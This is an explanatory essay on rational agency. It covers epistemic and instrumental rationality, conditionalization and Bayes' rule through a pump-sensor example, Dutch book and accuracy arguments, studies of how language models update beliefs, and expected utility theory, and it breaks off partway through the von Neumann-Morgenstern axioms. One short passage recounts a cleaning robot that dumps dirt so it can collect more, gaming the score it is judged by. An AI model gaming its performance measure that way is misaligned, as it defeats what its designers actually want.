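# Rationality in agents that process information toward goals: its epistemic and instrumental components

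## What it means for an agent to be rational

Rationality is a standard for judging how an agent handles information and acts on it. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and computer scientists don't always mean the same thing by the word, but two components recur in their accounts. Epistemic rationality is how well an agent's beliefs fit its evidence, and instrumental rationality is how well its actions serve its goals, given those beliefs.

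### Agents, evidence and utility

The most permissive definition of an agent comes from computer science. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, Russell and Norvig (1995) define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them. This includes people, robots with cameras and motors, and programs whose only inputs are keystrokes. It also includes organisations, if the reports they receive are treated as inputs and their decisions as actions. Russell and Norvig even count a clock as a degenerate agent. Because it perceives nothing, its owner has no reason to fault it for failing to reset itself on a trip from California to Australia. They intend the definition as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. The definition does not require a mind, so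 a program's "belief" may be just a stored number on which its actions depend.

Evidence is whatever affects what it is reasonable for an agent to believe. Philosophers disagree about what it consists of. Thomas Kelly, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006), reports one theory on which a person's evidence is everything the person knows and another on which it is the person's current mental states. For most purposes, an agent's evidence can be treated as the information it has received so far, together with what it knew at the start. What it is reasonable to believe depends on the total evidence. Kelly imagines a man who introduces himself as Fritz, which is ordinarily good evidence that Fritz is his name. Evidence that he is a pathological liar would remove that support, while a credible witness who calls him Leopold would directly support a rival claim. If it then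 emerged that an enemy had fabricated the story about the lying, the introduction would again support the name Fritz. An agent that considered only one of these items could hold a belief that its total evidence does not support.

Belief also comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. An agent with a credence of 0.9 in rain tomorrow is fairly confident that it will rain, and one with a credence of 0.5 thinks rain and no rain are equally likely. Probability theory provides the rules relating credences to one another.

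A goal is something that an agent acts to bring about. Agents usually have several competing goals, and an outcome can serve each of them well or badly, so theorists replace the list of goals with a single scale called utility. Utility is a number that expresses how much an agent values an outcome. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Briggs, 2014) defines the expected utility of an action as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

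### How either component can fail alone

An agent is epistemically rational to the extent that it believes what its evidence strongly supports, holds those beliefs as firmly as the evidence supports them, and does not believe what the evidence makes improbable. It is instrumentally rational to the extent that it takes suitable means to its ends, given what it believes.

A man who wants above all to be healthy might believe, against plain evidence, that smoking is good for him, and therefore smoke. His belief is irrational, but he acts sensibly given that belief and his goal, since smoking would make sense for him if it did improve health. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) shows the opposite failure. Someone intends to shop for groceries today and believes that this requires getting on the bike now, yet does not intend to get on the bike.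 If the belief about the bike is well founded, the shopper is irrational despite having made no mistake about the world.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines an agent as instrumentally incoherent if it intends an end, believes that it will achieve the end only if it now intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. This definition is narrow, and each qualification excludes agents who are not incoherent. A traveller who intends to reach Alaska need not intend to fly if a ship would do as well. A dentist who knows that pulling a tooth will hurt need not intend the pain, only the use of the instruments. A new doctoral student need not yet intend to hand in the final paperwork, since that intention can wait some years. The philosopher Joseph Raz accordingly notes that opportunities for this kind of incoherence may be very rare.

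In most poor choices, the agent takes a means that is less likely to work, or has greater drawbacks, than another it knows about. Expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as "the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality", covers these cases as well as those where the agent neglects an indispensable action, because it compares all the available actions.

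The dispute over whether the smoker's act is irrational, or only his belief, bears on how to keep the two components apart. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that it would be misleading to call the act irrational in either sense. He allowed that an irrational belief makes other beliefs that depend on it irrational, but thought it not worth saying the same of acts. A blog post, *Parfit on Epistemic and Practical Rationality* (2009), objects that this is arbitrary, because the man's own evidence makes it clear that smoking harms him, which gives him a clear reason not to smoke, and he fails to respond to it. If a conclusion drawn from an irrational belief is itself irrational, it is hard to see why an act based on the same belief is not.

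The objection is partly right, but the post also provides a way to settle most of the disagreement, which is to count errors separately from the things they affect. The smoker makes one error, an epistemic one, and it leaves both a belief and an act unjustified. Diagnosing or repairing an agent requires counting the errors. The smoker already chooses his means well, so lessons in how to choose them would not help him. He needs to look at the medical evidence again. In that sense his failure is epistemic and not instrumental, even though smoking is foolish.

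### Luck and bad goals

An agent can be both epistemically and instrumentally rational and still fail. Russell and Norvig describe a man who sees an old friend across the Champs Elysées, checks that there is no traffic, and starts to cross, only to be killed by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner at 33,000 feet. Crossing was rational because, given what he had perceived, it was very likely to succeed. They add that a pedestrian with radar for detecting falling doors would have been more successful but no more rational.

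The same holds for belief. An agent that follows misleading evidence will usually end up with a false belief, but "being mistaken is not the same as being unreasonable", as Kelly writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the extreme case, a demon fabricates everyone's experiences, so nearly everything a careful thinker believes about his surroundings is false. Many philosophers still judge him to be exactly as rational as a counterpart in the ordinary world who reasons in the same way from the same experiences.

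Ignorance is not always an excuse, however. Russell and Norvig argue that a pedestrian who steps into a busy road without looking acts irrationally, even though he has no information about the approaching truck. Crossing without looking is too risky even given the little he knows, and he could have looked first, as an ideal agent would have. Anyone who judges agents by the information they have must also judge how they get it.

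People accept the distinction between a good decision and a good outcome more readily than they apply it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate the quality of thinking behind medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. One case concerned a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded, and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good.

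Twenty students is a small sample, and each saw both endings, so some remembered and repeated their earlier rating. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 adults, each of whom read only one ending. The gap in ratings between the two endings was large, about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations, depending on whether the patient or the physician had made the decision. It also appeared among participants who said one should not take the outcome into account, though the estimate for that group is much less precise.

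Outcomes can be evidence about the quality of decisions. An observer who does not know what the decision maker knew can reasonably take a disaster, such as the space-shuttle accidents that Baron and Hershey mention, as a sign of faulty thinking. Their experiment ruled out this inference by giving the students all the relevant information that the physician had. An observer with that information learns nothing more about the decision from its outcome. They quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards, who wrote, "A decision is therefore a bet", and whether it was a good one depends on the stakes and the odds.

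Instrumental rationality does not guarantee that an agent's goals are worth having. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a certain button will start one. If he presses it, his action fits his beliefs and desires. Philosophers who hold that what a person ought to do depends only on that person's desires have to say that he ought to press it. Those who hold that it depends on what is of value can deny this, but both groups can agree that he has found an effective means to his end. The encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* presents normative decision theory, which studies how an agent's beliefs, desires and choices should fit together, as a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside which desires are appropriate.

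Sometimes someone else specifies an agent's goal. Russell and Norvig warn that a cleaning robot scored on the amount of dirt it collects might bring in a load of dirt every morning and quickly clean it up. The robot does very well by that score, and whoever chose the score made the mistake.

### Coherence and reasons

"Rational" has two meanings. When we ask what it would be rational for someone to do, we may be asking what would make the person's beliefs, intentions and actions fit together, or what the person has reason to do. The entry on instrumental rationality in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the two questions with a case that Bernard Williams made famous in *Internal and external reasons*. A woman wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of her contains gin, but it contains petrol. If she mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, her action fits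 with what she wants and believes. But if reasons depend on the actual facts, she has no reason to drink it. Williams thought it would be very odd to say that she has a reason to drink petrol, but he accepted that she acts rationally relative to her false belief.

Parfit (2001) argues in *Rationality and Reasons* that facts provide reasons, while the rationality of an act depends on the agent's beliefs. If someone falsely believes that their hotel is on fire, it may be rational for them to jump into the canal, although they have no reason to.

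This leaves out the agent's evidence, which can differ from both the facts and the agent's beliefs. Suppose the bottle has a gin label and stood among the other spirits. Then the woman's evidence supports her belief, and it is reasonable for her to mix the drink, whatever the liquid turns out to be. Suppose instead that it reeks of petrol and she pays no attention to the smell. Her beliefs, desires and actions may still cohere, but she can be criticised for disregarding evidence, a fault that checking for coherence alone would not reveal.

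Many philosophers who understand rationality as responding to reasons mean reasons that depend on the agent's evidence. An example of John Broome's illustrates a strong motive for this view. Lois has no way of knowing that the fish in front of her contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but nobody would call her irrational for eating it.

Philosophers now call coherence "structural" rationality and responsiveness to reasons "substantive" rationality, but they disagree about whether the two are distinct. Fogal and Worsnip (2021) defend a deep distinction. One example that supports it is a baseball fan who honestly overrates the evidence that the Orioles will win today. The fan's belief goes beyond the evidence, but none of the fan's attitudes conflict. Others try to reduce coherence to responsiveness to reasons, arguing that an incoherent agent must have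 at least one attitude that its reasons do not support. But suppose the evidence permits a credence of either 0.6 or 0.61 in a claim, and so either 0.4 or 0.39 in its denial. An agent with credences of 0.61 in the claim and 0.4 in the denial is incoherent, because they add up to more than 1, even though the evidence permits each one. The reduction works only if evidence never permits such a choice, or if adopting one credence changes what the agent has reason to think about the other. *Structural rationality and the separateness of requirements* (2026) takes a different view, on which coherence matters as part of wider theories of rationality and may have no importance on its own.

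The two components only partly match the two readings. Epistemic rationality, as defined here, is a matter of responding to evidence, so an agent whose beliefs are perfectly consistent can lack it. Instrumental rationality is much closer to coherence, because it takes the agent's beliefs as given and depends on whether its choices fit them. An observer can detect incoherence from the agent's attitudes alone, but has to know what evidence the agent had to judge whether its beliefs are reasonable.

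### The best action on the available information

Together, the components give a standard for the whole process from information to action, often called optimal information processing. Russell and Norvig define an ideal rational agent as one that, for every possible sequence of inputs, takes the action with the best expected performance, given the evidence from those inputs and its prior knowledge. What is rational at a given moment therefore depends only on the measure of success, the inputs so far, the prior knowledge and the available actions. Because "optimal" means best in expectation, not in actual outcome, an optimal agent will sometimes do worse than a careless one that gets lucky.

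In Russell and Norvig's definition, outside observers set the measure of success, whereas utility measures what the agent itself values. The two measures are the same when observers judge an agent by its own goals. The definition also sets no limit on how much computation the agent may use, though every real agent has one.

A simple case with invented numbers can make the standard precise. A controller has to decide whether to stop a pump or keep it running. It makes no difference whether the controller is an engineer or a program. One in ten pumps in this condition is faulty. Stopping a sound pump causes a loss of 10 in output, and running a faulty one causes a loss of 40 in damage. Stopping a faulty pump or running a sound one causes no loss. Before deciding, the controller can check a sensor that raises an alarm for 80% of faulty pumps and 20% of sound ones.

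| | Pump is faulty | Pump is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Chance before any sensor reading | 10% | 90% |
| Chance that the sensor raises an alarm | 80% | 20% |
| Cost of stopping the pump | 0 | 10 |
| Cost of running the pump | 40 | 0 |

The controller's only goal is to keep the cost down, so its utility is the negative of the cost. Its evidence is all these figures and whether the sensor has raised an alarm. It would fail epistemically if its credence in a fault were higher or lower than that evidence supports, and instrumentally if it chose the action with the higher expected cost given its own credence. If it stops a pump that turns out to be sound, it loses 10 but may still have decided rationally.

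## How evidence should change belief

Before the sensor gives a reading, the controller should have a credence of 0.1 in a fault, since one pump in ten is faulty. If the alarm then sounds, the controller should raise its credence, because staying at 0.1 would ignore the alarm. But it should not move to 0.8 just because the sensor raises an alarm for 80% of faulty pumps. That would ignore how few pumps are faulty, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect. The evidence supports a credence between 0.1 and 0.8, and a short calculation gives the exact value.

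### The rules of probability and conditionalization

Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, lists three rules for the credences an agent holds at any one time. No credence may be lower than 0. The agent must have a credence of 1 that one of the possibilities it is considering is actual. If two claims cannot both be true, its credence that one or the other is true must equal the sum of its credences in each. These rules imply that an agent's credences in a claim and its denial add up to 1, and that it cannot be more confident of a claim than of something the claim entails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the example of someone who violates this last requirement by being more confident that George Eliot wrote more than six novels than that she wrote more than five.

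Conditionalization relates an agent's credences at one time to its credences at a later time. An agent's credence in a claim given some evidence is its credence that both are true, divided by its credence in the evidence. When an agent that conditionalizes learns the evidence and nothing more, it calculates this ratio from its old credences and adopts it as its new credence in the claim. The result for the controller is easiest to see with 1,000 imaginary pumps that match its figures exactly.

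| | Faulty pumps | Sound pumps | Total | New credence in a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 180 | 260 | 80/260 = 4/13, about 0.31 |
| No alarm | 20 | 720 | 740 | 20/740 = 1/37, about 0.03 |

After an alarm, the pump must be one of the 260 in the first row, 80 of which are faulty. Most alarms are false, even though the sensor is right about four pumps in five, because sound pumps outnumber faulty ones nine to one.

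The same calculation is often written as Bayes' rule. The credence before the evidence is the prior, and the credence after it is the posterior. The likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. In the pump example, the controller starts with odds of 1 to 9 for a fault. An alarm is four times as likely from a faulty pump as from a sound one, so one alarm raises the odds to 4 to 9. A second alarm would raise them to 16 to 9, a credence of 0.64, provided that the sensor's errors on the two readings are independent. The order in which evidence arrives does not affect the final credence, because multiplication gives the same product in any order.

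An agent that conditionalizes also cannot expect its credence to move in a particular direction. The controller has a credence of 0.26 that the alarm will sound and 0.74 that it will not. Weighted by these credences, its two possible posteriors average exactly 0.10, its prior credence in a fault. If it expected the reading to make it more confident of a fault on average, it would already have reason to be more confident.

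Philosophers call an agent Bayesian if its credences obey the probability rules and it updates them by conditionalization. There are two main lines of argument that an agent should be Bayesian.

### Incoherent credences as losing bets

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed the older argument in the 1920s and 1930s. It assumes that an agent with a credence of 0.6 in rain regards 0.60 as a fair price for buying or selling a bet that pays 1 if it rains. If the agent also has a credence of 0.6 in no rain, it will buy a bet on each outcome, spending 1.20 in total. Exactly one of the bets pays 1, so the agent loses 0.20 whether or not it rains. An agent with credences of 0.4 and 0.4 would lose the same amount by selling both bets. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and an agent is open to one exactly when its credences break the probability rules.

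An agent that plans to update in some other way can be led into a similar sure loss through bets made at different times. Suppose the controller plans to move to 0.8 after an alarm. Its present credence in a fault given an alarm is 4/13, so it will now sell for 0.31 a bet that pays 1 if the pump is faulty and is called off, with the price refunded, if no alarm sounds. If the alarm does sound, it will buy the same bet back for 0.80. The payouts cancel and it has lost 0.49. To make the loss certain, a bookmaker also sells the controller a side bet that pays 0.49 if the alarm sounds, for which the controller will pay about 0.13. If the alarm sounds, the side bet's payout covers the 0.49 loss, and if it doesn't, the first bet is called off and the side bet pays nothing. Either way, the controller loses the 0.13 it paid for the side bet. The bookmaker needs to know the controller's plan, but needs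 no more information about the pump than the controller has.

One complaint is that a sensible agent could refuse to bet. Defenders reply that the bets only reveal an existing fault, since the agent values a guaranteed payment of 1 at 1.20 when it is split into two parts. This reply seems right, though it depends on the assumption that two bets together are worth the sum of their separate values. Carr reports a deeper dissatisfaction, which many philosophers share. Losing money is a practical reason to avoid incoherent credences, but one would expect them to be faulty as beliefs too.

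### Incoherent credences as inaccurate ones

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce offered an argument based on accuracy instead of money, which Richard Pettigrew and others have since developed. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the claim is true, or to 0 if the claim is false. One way to score inaccuracy is to add up the squares of each credence's distance from that ideal. If an agent has credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, the true claim contributes 0.4² = 0.16 and the false one contributes 0.6² = 0.36, so its inaccuracy is 0.52 whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.5 in each claim would always score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. The agent can therefore know, without checking the weather, that other credences are more accurate than its own.

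Under any measure of accuracy that is continuous and strictly proper, every set of credences that breaks the probability rules is less accurate, in every possible situation, than some set that obeys them. If a set obeys the rules, no other set is more accurate in every possible situation. A measure is strictly proper if an agent whose credences obey the probability rules always expects them to score better than any others. Squared error has this property. For example, if an agent has a credence of 0.1 that there is a fault, the expected squared error of a number *r* is 0.1(1 − *r*)² + 0.9*r*², which is lowest at *r* = 0.1.

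The argument depends on this condition. If the score were the plain distance from the ideal, without squaring, the same agent would expect to do best by reporting 0. Credences of 0.6 and 0.6 would score 1.0, the same as 0.5 and 0.5, so the argument against holding 0.6 and 0.6 would fail. Someone who rejects the conclusion can therefore reject the measure. Joyce defends strict propriety by arguing that any coherent credences are the only rational response to some body of evidence. If, on some measure, an agent with those credences expected others to score equally well, that measure would allow the agent to switch without any new evidence. Alan Hájek has criticised this argument and Pettigrew has defended it. Others derive strictly proper measures by averaging how well a credence serves an agent over many decisions.

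Graham Oddie objects that accuracy of this kind ignores how close a wrong answer is to the right one. The flag of Suriname has one star. Suppose one person is certain that it has two, while another is certain that it has either two or three and divides her credence equally between them. Squared error over the three possible answers is 2 for the first person and 1.5 for the second, so the second counts as more accurate. Oddie thinks the first is closer to the truth, because two is nearer to one than three is. Both people have coherent credences, so the case does not support incoherent ones, but it does make it harder to hold that accuracy is the only thing that makes credences good. Ben Levinstein's objection is more damaging to the accuracy argument for the probability rules. How much a belief's accuracy matters can depend on how the world turns out. For example, the accuracy of one's beliefs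 about a person's welfare can matter more if one comes to love that person. Levinstein shows that a measure which allows for this is no longer strictly proper, and that the argument then fails.

### The expected accuracy of conditionalizing

Joyce's argument concerns credences at one time. *Justifying conditionalisation* (Greaves and Wallace, 2006) extended the approach to updating. Greaves and Wallace proved that, before the evidence comes in, an agent expects conditionalizing to give it more accurate credences than any other way of responding.

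In the pump example, a policy assigns one credence to hold after an alarm and another to hold after silence, and the controller can use its present credences to calculate each policy's expected squared error. If it ignores the sensor and keeps 0.1 either way, its expected error in the claim that the pump is faulty is 0.09. If it conditionalizes, the expected error falls to about 0.075. If it neglects the base rate, moving to 0.8 after an alarm and 0.2 after silence, the expected error is 0.16, which is worse than ignoring the sensor. The proof treats each possible reading separately. Among the situations in which the alarm sounds, the controller gives 4/13 of the weight to those with a faulty pump, and under a strictly proper measure, a credence of exactly 4/13 minimizes expected error across those situations.

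The theorem assumes that the prior is coherent, that the measure is strictly proper, and that the agent already had a credence above 0 in the evidence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* makes explicit. It also assumes that the agent has a list of the things it might learn and will learn exactly one of them for certain.

An agent might agree beforehand that conditionalizing is the best policy and still ask, once the evidence arrives, why it should follow through. *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023) defends an argument by Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew that applies at this later point. The agent considers only the situations that its evidence leaves open, weights them by its old credences, and picks the new credences that do best in those situations. The calculation is the same as before, but the argument depends on the claim that the old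 weights are still right for the situations that remain. Pettigrew had abandoned the argument for a time before returning to it.

Carr points out a less obvious assumption, that an agent's credences do not affect the facts they are about. Suppose a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of managing a handstand will equal your credence that you will manage it. If your earlier credence in success, given that information, was 0.5, conditionalization requires your new credence to be 0.5. But if you became certain of success, you would succeed and your belief would be perfectly accurate, whereas at 0.5 your expected squared error would be 0.25. Carr still thinks that you should conditionalize, and concludes that the quantity in the theorem is not expected accuracy in the ordinary sense. In that case, the theorem does not show that conditionalizing is the best way to get accurate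 beliefs. This difficulty does not arise for the pump, because its condition does not depend on the controller's credences.

### Priors, surprises and absurd beliefs

Conditionalization updates an agent's existing credences, so the result depends on where those credences started. After the same alarm, a controller with a prior of 0.5 moves to 0.8, and one with a prior of 0.01 moves to 0.04. Greaves and Wallace's theorem applies to both, since it holds for any coherent prior, sensible or not. Philosophers who defend the uniqueness thesis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, hold that any body of evidence makes exactly one set of credences rational, and permissivists deny this.

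The usual reply is that priors matter less as evidence accumulates. After five independent alarms in a row, these two controllers would have credences of 0.999 and 0.91. But the controllers have to agree on how reliable the sensor is, they may have to act after a single reading, and an agent with a prior of exactly 0 will stay there through any number of alarms. A better reply for the pump is that evidence constrains the prior too, because the controller knows that one pump in ten is faulty. Often, though, no such frequency is available.

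An agent cannot conditionalize on evidence it did not foresee. Suppose the sensor starts to hum, a possibility the controller had never considered. The controller has no credence in a fault given a hum. Even if it had set aside some credence for "something else", its old credences would not determine how probable a hum is if the pump is faulty. In practice, agents invent new hypotheses and assign them fresh priors. This is reasonable, but it is not conditionalization, and the arguments above do not cover it. Uncertain evidence is easier to handle. If the controller half-hears a sound and has a credence of 0.7 that it was the alarm, it can use a rule proposed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and take the weighted average of its posteriors for alarm and no alarm, which is about 0.22.

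Finally, coherent beliefs can be absurd. A controller might have its sensor backwards, believing that the alarm sounds for 20% of faulty pumps and 80% of sound ones. When the alarm sounds, the controller conditionalizes correctly and lowers its credence in a fault to 1/37. No bookmaker can trap it with the bets described above. It also need not be more accurate than an incoherent agent. The accuracy argument shows that for each incoherent set of credences *some* coherent set is better, but many other coherent sets may be much worse. On a rainy day, someone with credences of 0.05 in rain and 0.95 in no rain scores 1.805, which is worse than the 0.52 scored by the incoherent agent with 0.6 in each.

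Most Bayesians accept this and treat coherence as necessary but not sufficient for epistemic rationality. They add further requirements, above all that credences should match known frequencies and chances, a requirement the backwards controller violates. It is less clear whether coherence is necessary for real agents, because the probability rules require certainty in every logical truth, including those nobody has proved.

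### Belief updating in language models

To test whether a language model updates in this way, researchers need to know its credences. An experimenter can measure a person's credences by offering bets or by paying for forecasts according to a strictly proper scoring rule. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a model cannot collect the money and that it is unclear whether it would care about it. Researchers therefore ask the model to state a probability, infer its credences from its choices, or look for them in its internal activity.

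Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested how well a language model learns a simulated user's preferences from the user's choices. The model acted as a booking assistant and had to work out the user's preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, it recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user wanted. After each round, the researchers tested it on 100 new sets of flights, where guessing would be right a third of the time. For comparison, they wrote a program, the Bayesian Assistant, that starts with equal credence in all 624 possible sets of preferences and conditionalizes on every choice. The program was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

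None of the eight language models came close. Llama 3 70B did best, rising from 45% to 58%. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51%, Qwen 2.5 32B from 42% to 49%, GPT-4.1 Mini from 40% to 42% and Gemma 2 27B from 37% to 40%, while the smallest versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen barely changed. Human participants, tested with 48 of the users, went from 39% to 47%. Neither extending the task to 30 rounds nor prompting the models to reason step by step made a meaningful difference.

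Qiu and colleagues then further trained two versions of each of the three smallest models. One learned to imitate an assistant that always knew the user's choice, and the other learned to imitate the Bayesian Assistant, including its many wrong guesses in the early rounds.

| Accuracy after five rounds | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
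| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Bayesian guesses, even when wrong, are better training examples than correct answers. In the first rounds, the correct answer often goes beyond what the evidence supports, so a model that learns to produce it gets no practice in remaining uncertain. Training on Bayesian guesses teaches the model what to conclude from the evidence so far. The skill also carried over to tasks outside the training. In a shopping task with real products, Gemma's accuracy was 54% before training, 61% after training on correct flight choices and 73% after training on Bayesian ones.

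A recommendation depends on a choice as well as a belief, so these figures alone cannot show that the beliefs improved. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the Gemma models with probes, simple programs that learn to estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. They could recover credences about the user's preferences from the middle layers of both trained versions, but almost nothing of the kind from the original model. The credences of the version trained on Bayesian guesses were closer to the Bayesian Assistant's than those of the other trained version. Shuffling the order of the user's earlier choices did not significantly affect how often either trained version agreed with the Bayesian Assistant, as expected of an agent that conditionalizes.

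Another approach tests whether a model's updates are consistent with its own stated probabilities. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) measures the distance between a model's updated credences and those that Bayes' rule gives, which it calls the information processing gap. The Bayesian credences were computed from the model's own stated priors and likelihoods over four fixed hypotheses. The idea goes back to the economist Arnold Zellner, who showed in 1988 that Bayes' rule neither loses nor adds information between input and output, although *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) stresses that this depends on how one measures information. Some ways of having a model take in evidence produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others produced updates that looked like a learned rule of thumb. Surprisingly, the rules of thumb often led to better performance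 on the task than exact updating did.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' stated probabilities are inaccurate about the world. The backwards controller's beliefs about its sensor are also inaccurate, so the more faithfully it applies Bayes' rule to them, the larger its errors become. Qiu and colleagues found something similar when they replaced the simulated users with 500 people. The Bayesian Assistant assumes that choices always reflect preferences, but people's choices sometimes did not, and the trained language models predicted those choices better than the Assistant did. A large information processing gap is therefore evidence of incoherence, but not of inaccurate belief.

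It also matters whether an agent's errors come from its priors or its updates. In experiments with biased coins, Gupta, Corona and colleagues found that models broadly followed Bayes' rule and that most of their errors came from bad priors (*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*). A Bayesian agent's changes of mind should be unpredictable from its prior. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tested models against this standard and found that they over-reacted to their first data and updated more sensibly after that. In poker, by contrast, Ilanyan and Jain found that Llama-3.1-70B under-reacted to its opponent's actions and stayed slightly closer to the odds from the cards alone (*Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*).

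None of the eight models in the original flight experiment was trained to reason at length before answering. Such reasoning made a large difference in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), which tested Qwen-2.5-32B, Phi-4, two versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen-3.6-35B. The models had to identify an invented protein from the results of up to six experiments, and the prompt stated the prior and all the relevant probabilities. With reasoning switched off, every model's final credence in the right answer was on average at least 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian program's. With reasoning switched on, the three newer models computed almost exactly the right posteriors, and the larger Gemma 4 identified proteins as well as the Bayesian program did.

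In a harder version, the likelihoods have no exact formula, so the agent has to estimate them by simulation. Models recognised this, but they had no way to run a simulation and sometimes made up the results. When Filbry and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro write and run code, it wrote a working simulation and again matched the Bayesian program.

Filbry and colleagues also looked for Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee a loss, in models' forecasts of real events, such as whether a film will score 95% or higher on a review site. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, the answers allowed a sure loss in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and probability rule. Asking the same questions in one conversation reduced the rate to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4. The models can evidently apply the rules to numbers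 within a conversation, but separate conversations with the same model do not share one set of credences. Filbry and colleagues recommend that systems built on language models keep an explicit record of their credences, so that each new conversation can start from the last one's posteriors.

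## How beliefs and goals determine a choice

After an alarm, the controller has a credence of 4/13 that the pump is faulty. To decide whether to stop the pump, the controller also has to weigh how bad each mistake would be. The pump is probably sound, and stopping a sound pump wastes output, but running a faulty one does far more damage.

### From means and ends to expected utility

The simplest principle connecting beliefs and goals with choice is means-end coherence, which an agent violates if it intends an end but not a means that it believes necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality considers someone who intends to stay in power and believes that this requires intending to kill a rival. If the principle required this person to intend the means, they ought to intend murder. Many philosophers therefore read it as ruling out only the combination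 of intending the end, believing the means necessary, and not intending the means. The person can become coherent by intending the murder, dropping the belief that it is necessary, or giving up the goal of staying in power, and the principle does not favour any of the three.

Means-end coherence also treats belief as all or nothing. Suppose someone believes that the only way to arrive on time is to steal a neighbour's car, but sees a very small chance of making it by bike. It is unclear whether this person can refuse to steal the car and still coherently intend to be on time. In an example from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book and can do so only if he accepts the commission, but if he accepts he will very probably never write the review. Whether he should accept seems to depend on how probable that is and how much harm a missing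 review would do. Means-end coherence also does not determine which of two competing goals matters more. The controller's goals are to avoid damage and to avoid lost output, and stopping the pump serves the first while running it serves the second.

Expected utility takes account of both the odds and the stakes. Suppose an action leads to outcome *x*₁ if event *E*₁ occurs, to *x*₂ if *E*₂ occurs, and so on, where exactly one of the events will occur and the action does not affect which. Then

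EU = *p*(*E*₁)*u*(*x*₁) + *p*(*E*₂)*u*(*x*₂) + … + *p*(*E*ₙ)*u*(*x*ₙ),

where *p* gives the agent's credences and *u* its utilities. The theory tells the agent to choose an action for which this sum is highest.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, *p* can stand for the agent's own credences, for objective chances, or for the credences that the evidence warrants. Using the agent's own credences isolates instrumental rationality. For example, the controller that has its sensor backwards has a credence of only 1/37 in a fault after an alarm. If it keeps the pump running, it chooses correctly given that credence, and only its beliefs are mistaken.

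### The decision threshold

Let *p* be the controller's credence in a fault. Stopping the pump loses 10 if the pump is sound, so its expected cost is 10(1 − *p*). Running it loses 40 if the pump is faulty, so its expected cost is 40*p*. Stopping is cheaper when 10(1 − *p*) is less than 40*p*, which means when *p* is greater than 10/(10 + 40) = 0.2. For any choice of this form, the decision threshold is

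cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

| | Credence in a fault | Expected cost of stopping | Expected cost of running | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 4/13 | 6.9 | 12.3 | Stop |
| No alarm | 1/37 | 9.7 | 1.1 | Run |

The controller should stop the pump after an alarm even though the pump is more likely sound than faulty. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so multiplying both by ten would leave it at 0.2. It would be 0.5 if the costs were equal and 0.01 if a miss cost 99 times as much as a false alarm.

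### What the axioms prove

One could accept that odds and stakes both matter and still ask why an agent should multiply them together and add up the results. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic answer in 1944. They considered an agent's preferences among lotteries, each of which assigns probabilities to outcomes, and, in the usual modern version, they imposed four conditions or axioms:

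- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, the agent is indifferent between B and some lottery that yields either A or C.
- Independence: mixing A and B in the same proportion with a third lottery does not change which of them it prefers.

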